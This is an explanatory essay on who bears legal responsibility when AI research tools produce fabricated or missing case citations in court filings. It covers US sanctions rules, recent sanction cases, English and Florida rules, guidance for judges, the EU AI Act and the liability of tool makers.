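These records rarely include precedents that AI tools missed. If the tools on both sides of Ortega's case failed to find *Sorrel*, the judge might decide her claim on *Pruitt* alone. Every citation in the file could still be accurate, so no court would have an AI error to record.

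## Who is responsible for errors: court rules, professional duties and AI law

Suppose an AI research tool attributes to *Hale* a sentence the court never wrote: "A landlord must keep shared stairs free of ice." A junior lawyer copies it into Ortega's brief, and her supervisor signs the brief without reading the case. A second lawyer, based near the court, also signs the brief and files it. The landlord's lawyer then reads it, followed by the judge. Any of these people could find the error by reading *Hale*, but American law places most of the duty to check on the lawyers who sign.

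### What a signature promises

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to nearly every document that asks the court for something. Whoever presents the document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Ortega's lawyer may therefore argue that *Hale* should cover ice, but she may not present an invented sentence as the court's words.

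The other side can ask for sanctions, but must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. The judge can also act without a request by ordering the lawyer to explain herself. Sanctions must be no harsher than needed to deter a repetition. Judges may not fine a client for a lawyer's bad legal argument, but the client can still lose the case over it.

Courts disagree about whether to penalize lawyers for honest mistakes. In Kansas, a judge asks only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires a finding of bad faith when a judge considers a penalty on their own initiative and the lawyer can no longer withdraw the document. The same careless brief could therefore lead to a fine in Kansas but not in New York.

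Lawyers also answer to state disciplinary authorities, which can reprimand, suspend or disbar them. Most states base their rules on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The duty of competence requires adequate knowledge and preparation, and the duty of candour forbids knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. Supervisors must take reasonable steps to see that their staff comply.

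The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, nonbinding guidance from July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. It says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and that a tool designed for lawyers may need less checking if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to trust it. Recent cases make it risky to rely on that exception. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a Connecticut lawyer's fabricated citations came from Descrybe.AI, a specialist legal research tool, and the judge still found that he had abandoned his responsibilities under Rule 11. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports a Pennsylvania ruling on eight fake citations and quotes a description of the tool that produced them as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

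Missing cases are harder to deal with under these rules. A lawyer must tell the court about binding authority she knows is directly against her client if the other side has not mentioned it. If Ortega's lawyer has read *Pruitt* and thinks it still binds the judge, she must disclose it. If her AI tool never found *Pruitt* and she doesn't know about it, she has not breached the duty of candour. She may have been incompetent, but that will only come up if somebody notices the missing case.

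### Five signatures on one brief

A patent case in Kansas shows how a judge divides the blame within a legal team. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), five lawyers signed a brief defending their expert witness. One of them had used ChatGPT to research and draft it. The brief quoted "Hockett v. City of Topeka", a case that does not exist. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge reading the brief, had handled. When the lawyers later removed the bad authorities, only three of their original case citations were left.

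| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Further sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Drafted it with ChatGPT and did not check the citations | Yes |
| Lead lawyer | Never read it | Yes |
| Senior lawyer at the lead lawyer's firm | Never read it; was abroad on holiday when it was filed | Yes |
| Associate at the same firm | Edited it, with instructions not to review the law | No |
| Local counsel | Read it on the day it was due and checked no citations | Yes |

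Robinson held that all five had violated Rule 11, because each had a duty to check the law himself and could not delegate it. The two who had not read the brief could have declined to sign it. She was more sympathetic to the associate, whose superiors had him edit the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience. The other four had to pay $12,000 in total, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition, $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026).

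The lead lawyer's firm banned its members from using AI, but the drafter belonged to a different firm. Such a ban does not help if the firm's lawyers sign other people's work without reading it.

American courts often let a lawyer from another state appear in a single case only alongside local counsel. In the Pennsylvania case, the local lawyer had sworn to remain responsible for the visiting lawyer's filings, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The visiting lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service, and the local lawyer had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a "lesson" to others (Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026)).

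Other judges have treated local counsel more harshly or more gently. In an Oregon family dispute over a winery, a visiting lawyer filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The court dismissed the case and fined that lawyer $15,500. It then ordered the local lawyer, who had not taken a meaningful part in the case, to pay 15% of $94,704 in costs and fees, or about $14,200 (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026)).

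In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found in late 2026 that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The Kansas local lawyer also received his brief on the last day and apologised, but Robinson sanctioned him. How much a late draft excuses a lawyer seems to depend partly on the judge.

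Lawyers who report their own mistakes tend to receive more lenient treatment. In Choe-Groves's *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, another Delaware patent case, the plaintiff's lawyer told the court himself that his use of AI had caused multiple errors in a brief, and the judge did not sanction him. At the other extreme, an Ohio judge held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline over what he called the "most egregious, inexplicable, and repeated" violations of Rule 11 he had seen (Mealey's, *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026)).

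### When the firm answers too

Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles business disputes, has the same rule. It recently had to decide what counts as exceptional in a case involving the lawyer who responded to false quotations by deleting the quotation marks.

The lawyer first explained that a paralegal's check had missed the errors. In a July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) replied that counsel cannot discharge his duties by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She told the lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, who had checked the result and why the false statements of law remained after the correction. The firm had to produce its AI policies and explain how it had told staff about them.

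On November 13 Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm. Brinsa reports that the firm's policy, adopted in July 2025, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that the firm had trained its staff in AI ethics before the lawyer filed the brief. Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. The lawyer had been leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He did not verify the authorities himself before filing the brief, though a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. Will did not order more training for him because he was already teaching the subject to colleagues.

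The ruling gives firms a good reason to write policies and train people. But a firm can prove much more easily that it held a course than that anyone follows the policy under a deadline. If courts accept courses and documents as enough, firms may spend money on those instead of on having a second lawyer check the cases.

Public offices face the same question. In *Fivehouse*, the case of the federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations, the judge summoned the leaders of the prosecutor's office to explain why the whole office should not share responsibility (Bloomberg Law's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026)). The office dismissed the prosecutor on March 11.

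### What the opponent has to do

Rule 11 does not require the landlord's lawyer to check Ortega's citations, although he would usually be foolish not to. If he finds the false quotation, he can tell the judge without first raising it with Ortega. The Delaware lawyer had objected that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him first, as American courts often require before one side complains to the judge. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

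The opponent's client pays for this work at first, but courts can shift the cost afterwards. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly. The prospect of repayment makes checking more attractive to a well-funded opponent, but it does little for a tenant without a legal database or the training to recognise a misstated holding.

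### Verifying citations or disclosing AI

Some courts require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, while others only require them to vouch for what they file. Florida had several local disclosure rules until its highest court replaced them all. Since June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a document for a Florida court represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) lets judges, after hearing from the signer, punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A separate order forbids local courts from adding their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

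A Florida signer vouches that a document has good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new promise about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who checks the authorities carefully and is still wrong has technically broken that promise, though the judge may choose not to punish her.

How much the promise covers is less clear. The invented sentence from *Hale* would plainly break it. A real quotation that doesn't support the argument might count as inaccurate citation or merely as a bad argument. A brief that cites *Pruitt* correctly, but doesn't mention that *Sorrel* may have undone it, contains only real authorities and quotes them accurately, so the older promise of good grounds would have to cover that error.

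Courts can also order a party to disclose its use of AI. In *Dorsey v. Jones* (Wright, 2025), a Delaware magistrate suspected that AI had produced false authorities in two briefs. He ordered the party who filed them to name any AI tool used in future, mark the passages the tool generated and confirm that a person had reviewed them. This helps a judge decide which passages to check, and it makes sense for someone who has already filed false citations.

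Requiring everyone to disclose AI use works less well. Research databases now have AI built in, so honest lawyers would have to attach a notice to almost every brief, and judges would soon stop reading them. A false citation does the same harm when it is a tired associate's mistake, and Florida's rule covers that case too. In 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate about AI use, but it dropped the idea the following year.

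### England after *Ayinde*

English courts reached much the same position in June 2025, when the High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were not real. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them in their work. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's research have the same duty.

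The court listed its possible responses: a public rebuke, an order to pay costs, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, proceedings for contempt and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It found that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

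The court also said that guidance alone was not enough. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical measures, and the court would ask about those measures in future cases. The Delaware firm passed a similar test. An English court applying this approach might also ask why the measures failed.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, consulted in early 2026 on whether to add formal rules on AI use. It proposed no general duty to disclose AI use in statements of case and written legal arguments, as long as a named legal professional takes responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to generate or reword the evidence. The distinction is sensible because only the witness can check whether a statement matches what they remember, whereas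 anyone can look up a citation.

### People without a lawyer

Rule 11 covers an "unrepresented party" as well as a lawyer, and Florida's new promise applies to both. If Ortega represents herself and copies the false quotation from a chatbot, she is responsible for it. But what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, so judges can expect less of her than of a lawyer.

In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), a man without a lawyer asked the court to make his opponent hand over information, and his request contained several incorrect citations. The judge gave him some latitude because he was not a lawyer, but she permanently refused the request and required him to certify any future use of AI. A tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists other Delaware litigants in the same position who escaped sanctions but had to disclose and certify their use of AI. In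 Colorado, according to Frank Unstructured's *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), plaintiffs without a lawyer faced the removal of their filings from the record, a duty to certify later filings and a referral to a legal-help clinic.

The clinic is the most useful of these measures because it supplies what the litigant lacked. An order to verify citations is reasonable when a free database has the case, but Ortega could look up *Hale* on CourtListener and confirm every word without learning from it that *Pruitt* is in doubt.

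She also has no lawyer to claim against. A client whose lawyer files a false citation can complain to the state's disciplinary authority and perhaps sue for malpractice, but a person who relied on a chatbot can only turn to its developer.

### Judges and their staff

The judge is the last person who can catch the false quotation before her ruling makes it law. Rule 11 does not bind her, but if she repeats the quotation, the parties can appeal or ask her to correct the ruling, and in a serious case they can file a complaint about her conduct.

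Guidance for judges therefore relies mainly on their own care. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, tells judges and staff to verify AI output independently, warns them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and suggests they consider whether to disclose their use of AI. In February 2026 the federal judiciary then issued guidance on the ethical use of AI, which Choe-Groves cited when deciding how to handle the Delaware patent brief. Delaware's own interim policy permits "safe and appropriate" use (Law360's *Del. Justices Set Guardrails For How Courts Can Use AI*). Under that policy, judges remain responsible for the accuracy of their work and may not delegate decisions to AI.

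The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, is more sceptical about using AI for legal research. It does not recommend AI for finding new information that judges cannot verify independently, but accepts that AI may remind them of material they already know. By that standard, judges could ask a chatbot to remind them of a leading case on icy stairs but should not ask it to find others.

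These documents regulate the user, whereas the European Union's AI Act also regulates the product. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The legislators were concerned that bias, error and opacity could affect the right to a fair trial and the rule of law. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, fall outside the category.

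Whether a research tool is high-risk depends largely on its intended user. A tool sold to judges is high-risk, but the same tool sold only to Ortega's lawyer is not, even though the lawyer's brief may lead the judge to the same mistake.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage known risks, keep technical records, achieve appropriate accuracy and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Courts that use these systems will have to assign that oversight to competent people. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this category (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

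Under the Act, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from that category if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. A tool that a court used to audit last year's sentences for inconsistency might qualify. The platform in Jiangsu sends deviation alerts while the judge is still drafting, so a European version would probably remain high-risk.

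### What the maker owes

The maker of a tool like the one that produced the invented sentence in *Hale* usually limits its liability by contract to a small amount. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI told users not to treat output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Under those terms, a tenant who lost a $40,000 claim after relying on the free version could recover at most $100, even if she proved that the chatbot's error caused her loss. A large law firm can try to negotiate better terms.

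Disclaimers protect a company less well against a claim that it lied about its product. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed like one. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling, in a case where the victim was an investor, that false claims about what an AI product can do may amount to fraud. A law firm that bought a research tool because of a promise about hallucinations would have to prove that the promise was false, that the firm relied on it and that the firm lost money as a result. Reliance and loss are hard to prove if the firm's lawyers had a professional duty not to rely on the tool.

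In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, leaving the insurer to respond to a stream of filings. To win, it will have to persuade the court that producing legal text for a user amounts to practising law, and that OpenAI is responsible for filings the woman chose to make.

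From December 9, 2026, new European rules on defective products will treat software as a product and make its maker liable for defects without proof of negligence. The rules usually won't help a person who loses a lawsuit because of a software error, since they compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses.

### Whether the lawyer should carry it all

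Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that it always leaves someone responsible. If a lawyer could blame the software, the software's maker could blame her prompt, and the court would have to investigate both before it could deal with the brief. She can open *Hale* in five minutes and, unlike the tool's maker, she knows what she wants the case to prove. The judge in *Fivehouse* thought lawyers should ask whether the time saved by AI "is worth the damage their career and professional reputation will suffer" (Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*).

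Fines alone are unlikely to persuade lawyers to check their briefs. Suppose a full check takes 200 minutes, worth $1,000 at $300 an hour, and one unchecked brief in 50 leads to a $5,000 fine. A lawyer who skips the check saves $1,000 and loses an average of $100 in fines. With these invented numbers, the fine would have to be ten times higher to make checking worthwhile on its own. Most of the deterrence must come from dismissal, public criticism and the loss of a client's case, which deter only lawyers who think they might get caught.

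Who bears the cost of checking also depends on how the lawyer charges. A client who pays by the hour pays for the checking, but a lawyer who works for a fixed fee, or for a share of the winnings like the lead firm in the Kansas case, gets no extra pay for it. Texas guidance, which Robinson quotes, tells lawyers not to charge clients for the time AI "saved". This is fair to clients, but an hourly lawyer then gains little by working faster unless she can take on more cases.

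The critics' best point is that AI companies have less reason to prevent false citations when those citations cost them nothing. Competition puts some pressure on them, since no law firm wants to pay for a tool that embarrasses it in court. But buyers can't easily compare error rates when vendors can withdraw from published tests and restrict independent ones. Full liability, though, could do harm, because a company that had to pay for every lost claim might stop answering legal questions from people who have no other help.

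Dividing responsibility by the kind of error would make more sense. A lawyer can catch an invented case, a false quotation or a misused holding by reading what she cites, and there is no good reason to excuse her from doing so. But reading those cases won't show her which ones the search missed. The tool's maker knows which courts its collection omits and can test its searches on thousands of questions with known answers. Requiring the maker to publish those gaps and its test results would give it a reason to improve the tool without reducing the lawyer's duties.

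Lawyers who decline to use AI at all could also be liable, a British legal taskforce has warned, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. For example, if a tool that most competitors use would have found *Sorrel* in a minute, the landlord might reasonably ask why his lawyer built the whole defence on *Pruitt*.
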